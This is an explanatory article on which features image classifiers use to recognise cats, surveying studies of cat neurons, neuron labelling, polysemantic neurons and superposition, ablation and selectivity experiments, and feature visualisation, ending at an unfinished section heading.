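# Which features image classifiers use to recognise cats

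## What counts as a cat feature in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "Persian cat" or "beagle". Since about 2012 most classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled photographs adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, until the network computes measurements that sort the photographs correctly. These measurements are called features. No one chooses them in advance, so researchers have to find out afterwards what they are. The features that bear on cats might concern ears, fur, outline, the sofa under the animal, or patterns that no person would notice.

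### From pixels to a score

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier whose internal workings researchers have studied more closely than any other's, takes 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, or 150,528 numbers. Its layers are mostly convolutional. A neuron in a convolutional layer multiplies the numbers in a small window of the image by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero (an operation called ReLU). The result is the neuron's activation at that window. The neuron applies the same weights at every window, so it produces a map of activations.

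A neuron might multiply three neighbouring grey values by the weights −1, 0 and 1 and add the results. Where dark fur on the left meets a white wall on the right, the values might be 40, 120 and 220, so the activation is 220 − 40 = 180. On the bare wall it is 0. On the cat's other side, where the wall is on the left, the sum is −180, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron therefore detects edges that are brighter on the right. Each later layer applies the same arithmetic to the previous layer's maps, so with each layer a larger part of the photograph can influence a single neuron.

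At the top, InceptionV1 averages each of its last 1,024 maps down to one number, aᵢ. For every class c it then computes a weighted sum, the logit:

logit(c) = b(c) + Σᵢ w(c,i) · aᵢ

A final step, softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities. If a whisker feature adds 2 to the logit of every cat breed, it makes cat breeds more probable relative to dog breeds but doesn't change the ranking among the cat breeds.

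A vision transformer, the main alternative to a convolutional network, cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Every layer updates each patch's list using a weighted mixture of the lists for all the patches, with weights computed from the image. Even the first layer can therefore combine information from two ears that are far apart, whereas a first-layer neuron in a convolutional network covers only a small window.

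*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning one number that the network computes from the picture. This is stricter than the everyday sense, in which a cat's features are its eyes and nose. The simplest candidate for a feature is the activation of one neuron. A more general candidate is a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, such as 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. Researchers need the general version because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

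### Present, used, and nameable

Suppose somebody reports that a network "uses whiskers to recognise cats". The report makes three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the feature is present, meaning that some neuron or direction activates strongly when the picture contains whiskers and weakly otherwise. A researcher can check this by collecting the images that activate it most. This is the easiest of the claims to support, but correlations between features make even this one harder to establish. Olah and colleagues point out that a detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's whole body would tend to activate together, though they are different features.

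A feature can be present in the network without affecting its answer. Suppose a sofa neuron in the last layer has an activation of 5 and a weight of zero into every logit. The network represents the sofa, but deleting the neuron changes none of the logits. Suppose a whisker neuron also has an activation of 5, but has a weight of 0.4 into "Siamese cat" and zero into "beagle". Deleting it lowers the Siamese logit by 2, which cuts the odds of Siamese against beagle by a factor of e², or about seven. Only an intervention like this, on the network or on the image, can show whether a feature affects the answer.

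Published tests do not always separate whether a network detects a feature from whether it uses that feature to classify images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that a much-cited experiment, which sets an object's texture against its shape, tends to link how salient a cue is with how much the network relies on it. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Most of these concern what makes the neurons fire or how earlier neurons produce that response, but one is that later neurons for circles and spirals draw on the curve detectors as one would expect. This shows that the next layer uses the curve detectors, but it does not measure how far any class score depends on curves.

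A separate claim is that the feature matches something a person would name, which isn't true of every useful feature. InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of their window and blur on the other. They seem to help find the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background, which would be useful for most pet portraits, but no ordinary word covers them and the researchers had not expected to find them. A name can also be too specific, since a neuron that somebody has labelled "cat's ear" after ten photographs may respond to any dark triangle. Olah and colleagues note that people arguing over such cases lack clear words for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

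### Why the labels leave the choice open

An image classifier is trained only to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. For each photograph, the training program computes this loss and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The label applies to the whole photograph and doesn't indicate which pixels show the cat rather than the carpet, or which parts of the cat the network should use. Two networks that give the same probabilities for the training photographs have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently.

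In a toy example, a classifier receives only three cues: ear shape (pointed or floppy), fur (cat-like or not) and background (indoors or outdoors). In the training set, every cat has pointed ears, cat-like fur and an indoor background, and every dog has floppy ears, fur that isn't cat-like and an outdoor background. Training therefore covers two of the eight possible combinations. A rule can label each of the other six as either cat or dog, so 2⁶ = 64 different rules all score 100% in training. Four of them are enough to illustrate the problem.

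| Test picture | Ears only | Fur only | Background only | Any two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby on a lawn | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| Fold-eared cat on a sofa | dog | cat | cat | cat |
| Hairless Sphynx cat on a sofa | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| Fold-eared cat on a lawn | dog | cat | dog | dog |
| Husky in the snow | cat | dog | dog | dog |
| Beagle on a sofa | dog | dog | cat | dog |

Each picture separates cues that appeared together in training, and no two columns match in every row. But the fur rule and the two-of-three rule both get five of the six animals right, so accuracy on unusual pictures would not distinguish them. Telling them apart requires checking which animal each gets wrong, which is the Sphynx for the fur rule and the fold-eared cat on the lawn for the two-of-three rule.

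The rule a classifier learns depends partly on how strongly each cue comes through. In a simple case, each cue is coded as +1 for the cat version and −1 for the dog version, all three weights start at zero, and the training set has equal numbers of cats and dogs. The three cues always match in the training pictures, so their weights receive the same updates and stay equal, which gives the two-of-three rule. If an earlier step happens to produce the background cue more strongly, as +3 or −3, its weight grows three times as fast and its contribution to the score is nine times that of either other cue. The background then decides every case, even though the labels are the same. In a real network, the strength of each cue depends on the architecture and on everything the earlier layers have learned.

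### Cat detectors that people designed

Before networks learned their own features, engineers chose them, so they knew what the program measured. Their results show that the toy case is plausible, because quite different cues each work fairly well on real photographs.

In *Cat Head Detection*, Zhang, Sun and Tang (2008) trained two detectors to find cats' heads in photographs. They labelled 10,000 pictures, mostly near-frontal, with nine points each: two for the eyes, one for the mouth and six for the ears. The positions of cats' ears relative to their eyes vary, so rotating and scaling the pictures can't align both across all heads. They therefore trained one detector on heads aligned by the tips of the ears, which kept the outline of the head sharp but blurred the face. They trained the other on heads aligned by the eyes, which kept the markings of the face but blurred the outline. Both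 detectors compared the strength of edges, sorted into six orientations, between rectangular regions of the image.

At 100 false alarms over the whole test set, the ear-aligned detector found 74% of the heads and the eye-aligned detector 75%. A classifier that combined the two found 92%. A single detector trained on heads aligned by a compromise between ears and eyes reached only 78%, so the gain came from handling outline and face texture separately before combining them. The task was to distinguish cat heads from anything else in a photograph, so the results don't show whether either cue would tell a cat from a fox.

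Elson, Douceur and colleagues, in *Asirra* (2007), proposed a test for keeping automated programs off websites by asking visitors to pick out the cats in twelve photographs of cats and dogs. People passed 99.6% of the time. Golle (2008), in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, attacked the test using only colour and texture, without identifying parts such as ears or eyes. He gave these measurements to support-vector machines, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes, and they classified 82.7% of single pictures correctly. At that rate, a program would get all twelve right about 10% of the time (0.827 to the twelfth power), compared with an earlier estimate of 0.2% for such attacks.

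*Cats and Dogs* (Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2012) measured shape and fur separately on the same animals. It introduced the Oxford-IIIT Pet set, 7,349 photographs of 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds. For shape, it compared how well templates of a cat's face and a dog's face, each with eight movable parts, fitted the picture. This alone separated cats from dogs with 94.21% accuracy. For fur, it counted small texture patterns, which gave 82.56% over the whole picture and 87.78% when the counts also took account of where the head and body were. Combining shape with the best of these fur measurements gave 94.89%, so fur predicted the label well by itself but added less than one point to shape. On 24,990 Asirra pictures, the face templates reached 92.9%, ten points above Golle's result.

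When the task was instead to identify the breed, a classifier using the fur measurements picked the right one of twelve cat breeds 64.27% of the time, against about 8% for guessing. Adding the face scores, which measured only how cat-like or dog-like a face was, did not help. A feature that is nearly sufficient for one task can be useless for another, so what a classifier learns about cats depends on its other classes.

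### The pictures behind the evidence

Kaggle's 2013 Dogs vs Cats competition offered 25,000 labelled photographs from the Asirra collection, half of cats and half of dogs. With only two classes, a network can use any difference between pet cats and pet dogs, and it never has to separate a cat from a lynx. By then contestants no longer had to design features themselves. FastML's *Yesterday a kaggler, today a Kaggle master* describes an entry that came 8th of 215 by taking features from networks that others had already trained and fitting simple classifiers on top.

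CIFAR-10 has 6,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, for each of ten classes, including cat, dog, deer and frog. A cat's head may be only a dozen pixels wide, too few to show whiskers, so findings about fine detail on this set carry over poorly to full-size photographs. AFHQ (Animal Faces-HQ) instead has roughly 5,000 close-ups each of cats, dogs and wild animals at 512 by 512 pixels. The face fills the frame, so the set suits experiments on eyes, ears and muzzles but is of little use for studying bodies or rooms.

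Most of the work on individual neurons uses the standard version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs. No class is called "cat", but five cover domestic cats: tabby, tiger cat, Persian cat, Siamese cat and Egyptian cat. A researcher has to add up the probabilities of all five to get the network's probability for "cat", and a feature that favours tabby over Siamese is different from one that favours cats over dogs. The tiger cat class is also unreliable. It is meant for house cats with striped coats, which makes it hard to tell from tabby. Some of its training photographs also show tigers, so a network that treats a tiger's face as evidence for "tiger cat" has learned its labels correctly.

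Dogs have 118 classes, with about 150,000 training photographs against 6,500 of domestic cats, and much of the network's error depends on how well it tells one terrier from another. Unsurprisingly, Olah and colleagues found that many neurons in InceptionV1 detect dogs, including their heads. When they traced how the network builds up an animal head through its layers, the example was a dog's head.

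## Is there a single neuron that recognises cats?

Every classifier with a class for cats has a cat neuron at its output, since the logit for "tabby" is a single number that rises with the evidence for a tabby. Training with labels produces this output neuron, but it doesn't guarantee that any neuron in an earlier layer responds to cats and little else, or that the network's answer would depend on such a neuron. Researchers have found earlier neurons that respond strongly to cats, but they disagree about how much these neurons matter.

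### The cat neuron of 2012

The best-known cat neuron comes from a network that had no class for cats. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a network at Google on 10 million unlabelled colour images, each a 200-by-200-pixel frame from a different YouTube video. The network was an autoencoder, which means that training adjusted its weights so that each stage's input could be reconstructed from what the stage computed. A second term in the loss penalised activity, which favoured neurons that respond to few images.

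The network had nine layers, formed by repeating a three-layer stage three times. In the first layer, each neuron computed a weighted sum over an 18-by-18-pixel window. The second layer pooled these sums over small neighbourhoods by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so shifting a pattern slightly changed the output little. The third layer subtracted the local average and divided by the local contrast. Unlike a convolutional network, the network had separate weights for every position, which brought the total to one billion. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

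To find out which neurons, if any, responded to cats after training, Le and colleagues built a labelled test set of 10,000 cat faces, from the collection that Zhang and colleagues had built for their cat-head detectors, and 18,409 pictures drawn at random from ImageNet. For each neuron, they found the lowest and highest activation and placed 20 equally spaced thresholds in between. At each threshold, they classified a picture as a cat if the neuron's activation exceeded it. They scored each neuron by the accuracy of its best threshold and took the neuron with the highest score as the cat neuron.

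| Rule for "cat face or not" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer "not a cat" | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the same network before training | 66.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 67.1% |
| Best of 100,000 training patches used as templates | 67.2% (67.8% in the paper's table) |
| Best neuron when trained without contrast normalisation | 69.3% |
| Best neuron in the full trained network | 74.8% (74.6% in one table) |

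Choosing the best of many neurons by their scores on the test pictures inflates the chosen neuron's score. But the best neuron in the untrained network, chosen the same way, scored only 1.2 points higher than always giving the same answer. Most of the ten-point gain therefore came from training rather than from this selection.

Still, 74.8% is a modest score. The neuron got about 7,160 of the 28,409 pictures wrong, while a rule that never answers "cat" would get 10,000 wrong. The accuracy figure doesn't separate missed cats from false alarms. A neuron with this score and no false alarms would find only about 2,840 of the 10,000 cats, and one that found every cat would also mislabel about 7,160 other pictures as cats.

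Dean and Ng (2012) announced the result to the public in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, writing that the network "had never been told what a cat was". This is true of its training, which used no labels, but the researchers needed 28,409 labelled pictures to locate the neuron and set its threshold.

The result also depended on what people film. Le and colleagues tested for cats because cats are common on YouTube. When they removed every training image in which a standard face detector found a human face and retrained the network, the accuracy of the best face neuron fell from 81.7% to 72.5%. They reported no similar check for cats. They also did not test the cat neuron separately on foxes or small dogs, so it may respond to furry faces in general.

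The autoencoder had no output for "cat", so the neuron couldn't affect a classification. Le and colleagues later used labels to train the whole network further on about 22,000 ImageNet categories. Starting from the weights learned without labels raised accuracy from 13.6% to 15.8%. They didn't measure whether the cat neuron contributed to the gain.

### Naming a neuron by what it overlaps with

Classifiers trained with labels contain similar neurons. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes two in the fifth convolutional layer of a network that classified a photograph of a cat as "Egyptian cat". Neuron 111 activated strongly on the cat's face, and the nine images that activated it most were all of cats. The top nine images for neuron 151 were all of human faces, but it also responded to the cat's face and a lion's, so anyone who looked only at those nine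 images would have called it a human-face detector.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) replaced this kind of inspection with a measurement in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They collected images in which people had labelled regions by object, part, material, texture and other categories, using 1,197 labels in all. A pixel on a black cat's leg, for example, has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

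Network Dissection runs all these images through the network and records each neuron's map of activations. For each neuron it finds the activation that only 0.5% of positions exceed. It enlarges the map to the size of the labelled image and marks every pixel above this threshold. Then it compares the marked pixels with each label's pixels, added up over the images:

IoU = (pixels that are both marked and labelled) / (pixels that are marked, labelled or both)

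IoU (intersection over union) is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A neuron counts as a detector if its highest IoU with any label exceeds 0.04, and it takes that label's name.

This cut-off is low. Suppose a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, the label "cat" covers 4,000, and 400 are in both. The IoU is 400 / (1,000 + 4,000 − 400), or about 0.087, more than twice the cut-off. If no other label scores higher, the neuron is named "cat", although 60% of the pixels it marks lie outside any cat and it misses 90% of the cat pixels.

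Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested the automatic names in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, by showing people the image patches that activated a neuron most and asking whether a given name described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic names are therefore more reliable for objects in late layers than for simple patterns in early ones.

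Unit 372 in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b shows how an early neuron can be mislabelled. Its best-matching label is "cat", but on closer study it appears to detect left-oriented whiskers. The labelling method can only choose among the labels it has, and because whiskers lie on cats, the region the neuron marks overlaps with the region labelled "cat". Several other neurons in mixed3b have the same problem. They look like detectors of curves, boundaries or eyes, but their best match is a whole object that so early a layer is unlikely to detect. If deleting unit 372 made a network worse at recognising cats, someone relying on the label might think the network had lost a detector for the whole animal, when it had probably lost one cue from one side of the face.

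A neuron's name also applies only to a particular training run, because further training can change what the neuron detects. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further to classify places, one neuron changed from detecting dogs to detecting horses, and another from dogs to cows. They suggest this happened because those animals appear in scenes from many of the new classes, such as pasture and corral.

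They also compared networks trained with and without human labels. AlexNets trained without labels, on tasks such as adding colour to grey photographs or reassembling shuffled pieces of an image, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. Le and colleagues used a different network and task, so this result doesn't contradict their finding of a cat neuron, but it suggests that training without labels doesn't routinely produce such neurons.

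Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to find better names for neurons by combining labels with AND, OR and NOT. Their program starts with single labels and keeps the ten that best match a neuron. It then extends each with further labels, keeps the ten best combinations, and repeats. They applied it to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, another convolutional classifier, which was trained to recognise places and had no class for cats.

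Network Dissection had named one of these neurons "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten labels raised this to 0.17 by combining tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds and excluding football fields. The neuron responded to sports grounds in general. Across all the neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. The average could not have fallen, because the program can always keep a shorter formula, but a gain of 68% is large. Even so, the overlap is still low, and a formula can't name a feature that nobody labelled. One neuron matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because it detected vertical rails, for which there was no label. Unit 372 would have the same problem if the collection had no label for whiskers.

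### One neuron with several meanings

Some formulas combine unrelated things. Mu and Andreas read the formulas for a random sample of 128 neurons and judged that 69% of the neurons had learned a meaningful combination. The other 31% were polysemantic, with formulas such as "operating room OR castle OR bathroom".

The standard example in InceptionV1 is unit 55 of layer mixed4e, which *Feature Visualization* (2017) had already discussed. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that the neuron isn't detecting a resemblance between these, such as headlights that look like eyes, because images synthesised to activate it contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. A strong activation therefore can't show by itself whether a cat or a car is in the picture, so later layers have to combine it with the activations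 of other neurons to distinguish the two.

Polysemantic neurons also make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues explain neurons that respond to several unrelated things by superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over several neurons and so stores more features than it has neurons. As evidence, they describe a neuron in layer mixed4c that responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top, and appears to detect only cars. The next layer spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a dedicated neuron. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs, the mixture can't be merely a failure to tell them apart.

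For example, suppose there are four neurons, A, B, C and D, and each feature gives exactly two of them an activation of 1. A cat's face activates A and B, a car front activates A and C, and a dog's snout activates A and D. Four neurons form six pairs, so they can represent six features. A neuron in the next layer can detect the cat's face by adding A and B, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU, which gives 1 if both are on and 0 if only one is. Someone who studied only A would find that it responds to cats, cars and dogs.

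The scheme breaks down when certain features appear together. If a picture contains a cat's face and also the feature stored on C and D, all four neurons are on, and the next layer detects all six features, including a car front that isn't there. Superposition therefore causes the fewest errors for features that rarely appear in the same picture. Olah and colleagues make the same point about cars and dogs, noting that a later layer can still recover the dog as long as the two don't occur together. Real activations vary in strength and overlap less neatly, but the trade-off is the same.

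Although features can be spread in this way, single neurons still match nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures of neurons do. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify places. They applied a random rotation, which replaces every neuron with a mixture of all 256. The layer keeps exactly the same information, because the next layer can undo the rotation, but the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons did. However, this arrangement isn't necessary for accurate classification. When the researchers retrained the upper layers, accuracy reached 51.9% with the original neurons and 51.7% with the mixtures.

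Comparing a neuron with a random mixture of neurons is also a weak test, because a feature in superposition lies along a specific direction that a random rotation would almost never find. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) searched for such directions with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions. The search found curve detectors that were missing from the well-studied family of curve neurons.

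### Deleting the cat neurons

Overlap and top images can't show whether a network uses a neuron, so researchers delete it and measure the damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than the rest. They scored each neuron with a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

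Here μmax is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μrest is its average across all the other classes. On CIFAR-10, a neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 across the other nine classes has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

A neuron with a high selectivity score can still respond strongly to more than one class. If a neuron averages 6 for cats, 5.4 for dogs and 0 for the other eight classes, μrest is only 0.6 and the selectivity is about 0.82, even though the neuron would be nearly useless for telling a cat from a dog.

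To delete a neuron, the researchers set its activation to zero at every position in every test image and measured how much the network's loss rose. In a CIFAR-10 network, fixing neurons at their average activation reduced accuracy more than setting them to zero, so a neuron's importance depends partly on the value that replaces its activation.

The experiments used three types of network, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the digit network, a neuron's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage done by deleting it, with a rank correlation of 0.095 on a scale from −1 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so deleting more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for nearly all of this correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, deleting selective neurons did no more damage than deleting unselective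 ones.

In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) summed up their findings by writing that "cat neurons" were "no more important than confusing neurons". They used "cat neurons" as shorthand for neurons selective for any class, and their analysis didn't single out cats. They also noted that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. A neuron selective for whiskers or ears might behave differently.

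Another difficulty is that the loss averages over all classes. If deleting a neuron made the ImageNet network fail on all five domestic-cat classes out of 1,000 and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point. This is less of a problem for CIFAR-10, where cats are a tenth of the test pictures, so deleting a neuron essential to recognising them would noticeably lower overall accuracy.

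In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the deletions and measured accuracy on each class separately. When they deleted a neuron that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy dropped by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Deleting a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, deleting that neuron alone lowered accuracy by over 10% on at least one class.

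The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some large drops in accuracy by chance, so the researchers also deleted random mixtures of neurons in the same way. These deletions caused smaller drops. The researchers confirmed the earlier result that selectivity is a poor guide to a neuron's importance for overall accuracy, but found that it is a good guide to how badly deleting the neuron hurts the worst-hit class. An average over all classes can therefore hide a neuron that matters a great deal to one of them.

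These experiments still don't show that each class depends on a single neuron. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also deleted neurons in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. A neuron's selectivity was also often a poor guide to which class deleting it would harm most. A simple classifier trained to predict that class from the neuron's selectivity for every class was right for only 38% of neurons, though this is far above chance with 365 classes. Their published examples involve beds, waterfalls and wheels, so the size of the effect for cats has to be inferred.

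Deleting neurons one at a time can also underestimate their importance. If two neurons both detect whiskers and the next layer needs only one of them, the network loses the feature only when both are deleted. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that deleting pairs of neurons did more damage than the two separate deletions added together.

Deleting many neurons hasn't settled the dispute, however. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an earlier study in which deletions of several neurons suggested that selectivity helps slightly. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), by contrast, deleting the most selective neurons of a trained ResNet-50 first reduced accuracy less than deleting neurons in random order. That experiment again measured overall accuracy, so it can't rule out heavy losses in a few classes.

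### Training a network to do without them

A deletion experiment removes a neuron from a network whose other weights developed alongside it. It can show that this network relies on the neuron, but not that a network has to learn such neurons to classify well. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested the latter by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

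loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity)

If α is negative, selectivity raises the loss. For example, with α = −1 and an average selectivity of 0.4, the loss goes up by 0.4, so training favours neurons that respond to many classes. A positive α has the opposite effect.

Cutting the average selectivity of a ResNet-20 by a factor of 2.5 on CIFAR-10 did not affect test accuracy. Cutting it by a factor of about 20, nearly to zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity, even slightly, reduced accuracy in every network tested.

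Training might have moved the cat detectors from single neurons into combinations of neurons, which the index doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos checked by searching for the most selective weighted combinations, and found that these had also become less selective. They left the output layer out of both the penalty and the measurements, because its neurons have to be selective for the network to give an answer. A CIFAR-10 network can therefore recognise cats almost as well when hardly any neuron below the output layer prefers one class.

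This is compatible with the damage that Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured, because a network trained in the ordinary way can come to rely on a bed neuron even though another network could have learned to recognise bedrooms without one. Neither experiment establishes the stronger conclusion that selective neurons are a distraction for anyone studying a trained classifier.

It is also less clear that the result applies to neurons selective for features rather than whole classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which deleting neurons selective for the orientation of edges hurt accuracy more than deleting less selective ones. Edge orientation is much simpler than a pair of pointed ears, but the finding suggests that a network may depend on detectors for parts and patterns even if it could do without one for the whole cat.

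## What do synthesised images show that a network looks for?

Deleting a neuron shows how much a classifier depends on it, but not what it detects. To find that out, researchers can collect photographs that strongly activate the neuron or use feature visualisation, in which a program computes such an image from scratch. The computed images can contain recognisable eyes, fur and whiskers, but some of their content comes from the program rather than the network.

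### Changing the pixels instead of the weights

During training, a program keeps the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. The researcher first picks a number to maximise, called the objective. It can be a neuron's activation at one position, its total activation over the whole image, or the logit of a class such as Siamese cat. If f(x) is this number for an image x, the goal is to find

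x* = arg max f(x)

which means the image for which f is largest. The usual search method is gradient ascent. Step 4 below gives its update rule as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes it.

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute f(x).
3. Work backwards through the layers to find the gradient ∂f/∂x. For each pixel, this is the rate at which f rises as the pixel gets brighter.
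4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps or until f stops rising.

For the earlier neuron, which multiplies three neighbouring grey values by −1, 0 and 1, noise values of 118, 125 and 122 give an activation of 4. The gradient equals the weights, so with a step size of 10 the values become 108, 125 and 132, and the activation rises to 24. After 14 steps the left pixel is black (0), the right pixel is white (255) and the activation can't rise any further. The result correctly shows an edge that is brighter on the right. But the middle pixel is still 125 because its weight is zero, so its grey is left over from the noise and carries no information about the neuron.

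In a network with many layers, f has many separate peaks, and gradient ascent climbs a nearby one, so different starting noise can lead to different images.

The synthesised image also depends on the objective. A program that maximises the probability of "Siamese cat" can succeed by lowering the logits for other classes, such as tabby and beagle, without adding anything Siamese to the image. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising the Siamese logit instead produces better-looking images, but leaves open whether this is because it avoids that shortcut or because softmax makes the search harder.

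### Why the first result is noise

Without further measures, this procedure on a real network produces a fine, meaningless-looking grain that strongly activates the neuron. If the search runs long enough, some of what the neuron detects in photographs also appears, but the grain dominates. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

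Researchers don't fully understand where the grain comes from. One important source seems to be layers that skip positions to save computation. Suppose a layer's windows are three pixels wide and move two pixels at a time. Every second pixel then falls inside two windows, while the rest fall inside one. A pixel in two windows can affect f twice as much, so the gradient alternates between small and large values even if the neuron doesn't detect stripes. Every step adds a little of this pattern to the image.

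### What the remedies add

Researchers suppress the grain by restricting the search, and each restriction brings in assumptions about what images should look like.

The most direct approach is to penalise rapid changes in brightness. The program subtracts from the objective a term that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, or it blurs the image slightly at every step. This removes grain, but it also discourages real edges and fine lines. A cat's whisker may be only a pixel or two wide, so its absence from a smoothed image is poor evidence that the neuron doesn't respond to whiskers. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving strong edges, reduces this problem a little.

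Another approach is to move the image randomly before each step, so that only patterns that still work after small movements remain. *Feature Visualization* shifted its images by up to 16 pixels, rescaled them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and shifted them again by up to 8 pixels, over 2,560 steps. This averages out grain that depends on exact alignment with the network's windows. But if the network also uses such precisely placed patterns on photographs, the visualisation leaves them out too.

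The program can also use a Fourier transform to represent the image as a sum of waves, and adjust those waves instead of the pixels. The waves range from broad changes between light and dark to pixel-sized ripples, and in photographs the broad waves are much stronger. If the program scales the waves to match this imbalance, each step changes broad shapes a lot and fine ripples only slightly. *Feature Visualization* combined this with a similar correction for colour, based on how colours vary together in the training photographs. Neither correction changes where the peaks of f lie, but both affect which peak the search reaches, so the resulting image depends partly on the statistics of photographs.

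The strongest restriction is a learned prior. A second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, turns a short list of numbers into an image, and the search adjusts only that list. This gives the most lifelike results but makes it hard to tell which network contributed what. If the generator has learned to draw ears whenever it draws a cat's face, ears will appear in the visualisation of a neuron that detects only eyes.

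### How a fur detector came to look like a dog's head

Even a clean image shows only one way of activating a neuron. For example, the ordinary procedure gave an image with a pair of eyes and downward-curving edges for unit 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, so the neuron looked like a detector for the top of a dog's head.

To check for other possibilities, *Feature Visualization* generated several images at once and added a diversity term to the objective, which rewards them for differing. The program first summarises each image by a table called a Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of neurons i and j in a layer:

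G(i,j) = Σ aᵢ(x,y) · aⱼ(x,y), summed over all positions (x,y)

An entry is large when two neurons are active in the same places. The table ignores where those places are, so it describes texture and style better than layout. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between these tables, summed over all pairs of images. The penalty for a pair grows with its similarity, from none at 0, when the images activate entirely different neurons, to the maximum at 1, when their tables are identical.

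With this term, some of the images for unit 143 had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. The images mostly had the texture of fur in common. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly supported this reading, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Someone who had seen only the first image would have expected the neuron not to respond to the spoon.

Optimising the images to differ from one another can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and divide a feature in unnatural ways, such as mixing kinds of ball that a person would keep apart. But it also helped reveal the mixture of cats, foxes and cars in unit 55 of mixed4e.

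### Photographs as an alternative

Dataset examples revealed the spoon. These are usually the photographs that activate a neuron most, but sampling the whole range of activations is more informative, because a neuron that responds strongly only to cats may respond weakly to many other things.

Dataset examples show what activates the neuron in ordinary use, and they need no penalties or random movements. But if a neuron detects whiskers, its top photographs will also contain noses, eyes and perhaps sofas, and the photographs alone don't show which of these matters. Synthesised images can help separate the features that cause the activation from those that merely accompany them. Gradient ascent should add a nose to a whisker detector's image only if the nose raises the activation or one of the remedies introduces it.

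A synthesised image shows a pattern sufficient to activate the neuron, often far more strongly than any photograph does, but that pattern may never occur in a photograph of a cat. Researchers can test whether the benefit of isolating what activates the neuron outweighs this weakness.

### Can people predict activations from these images?

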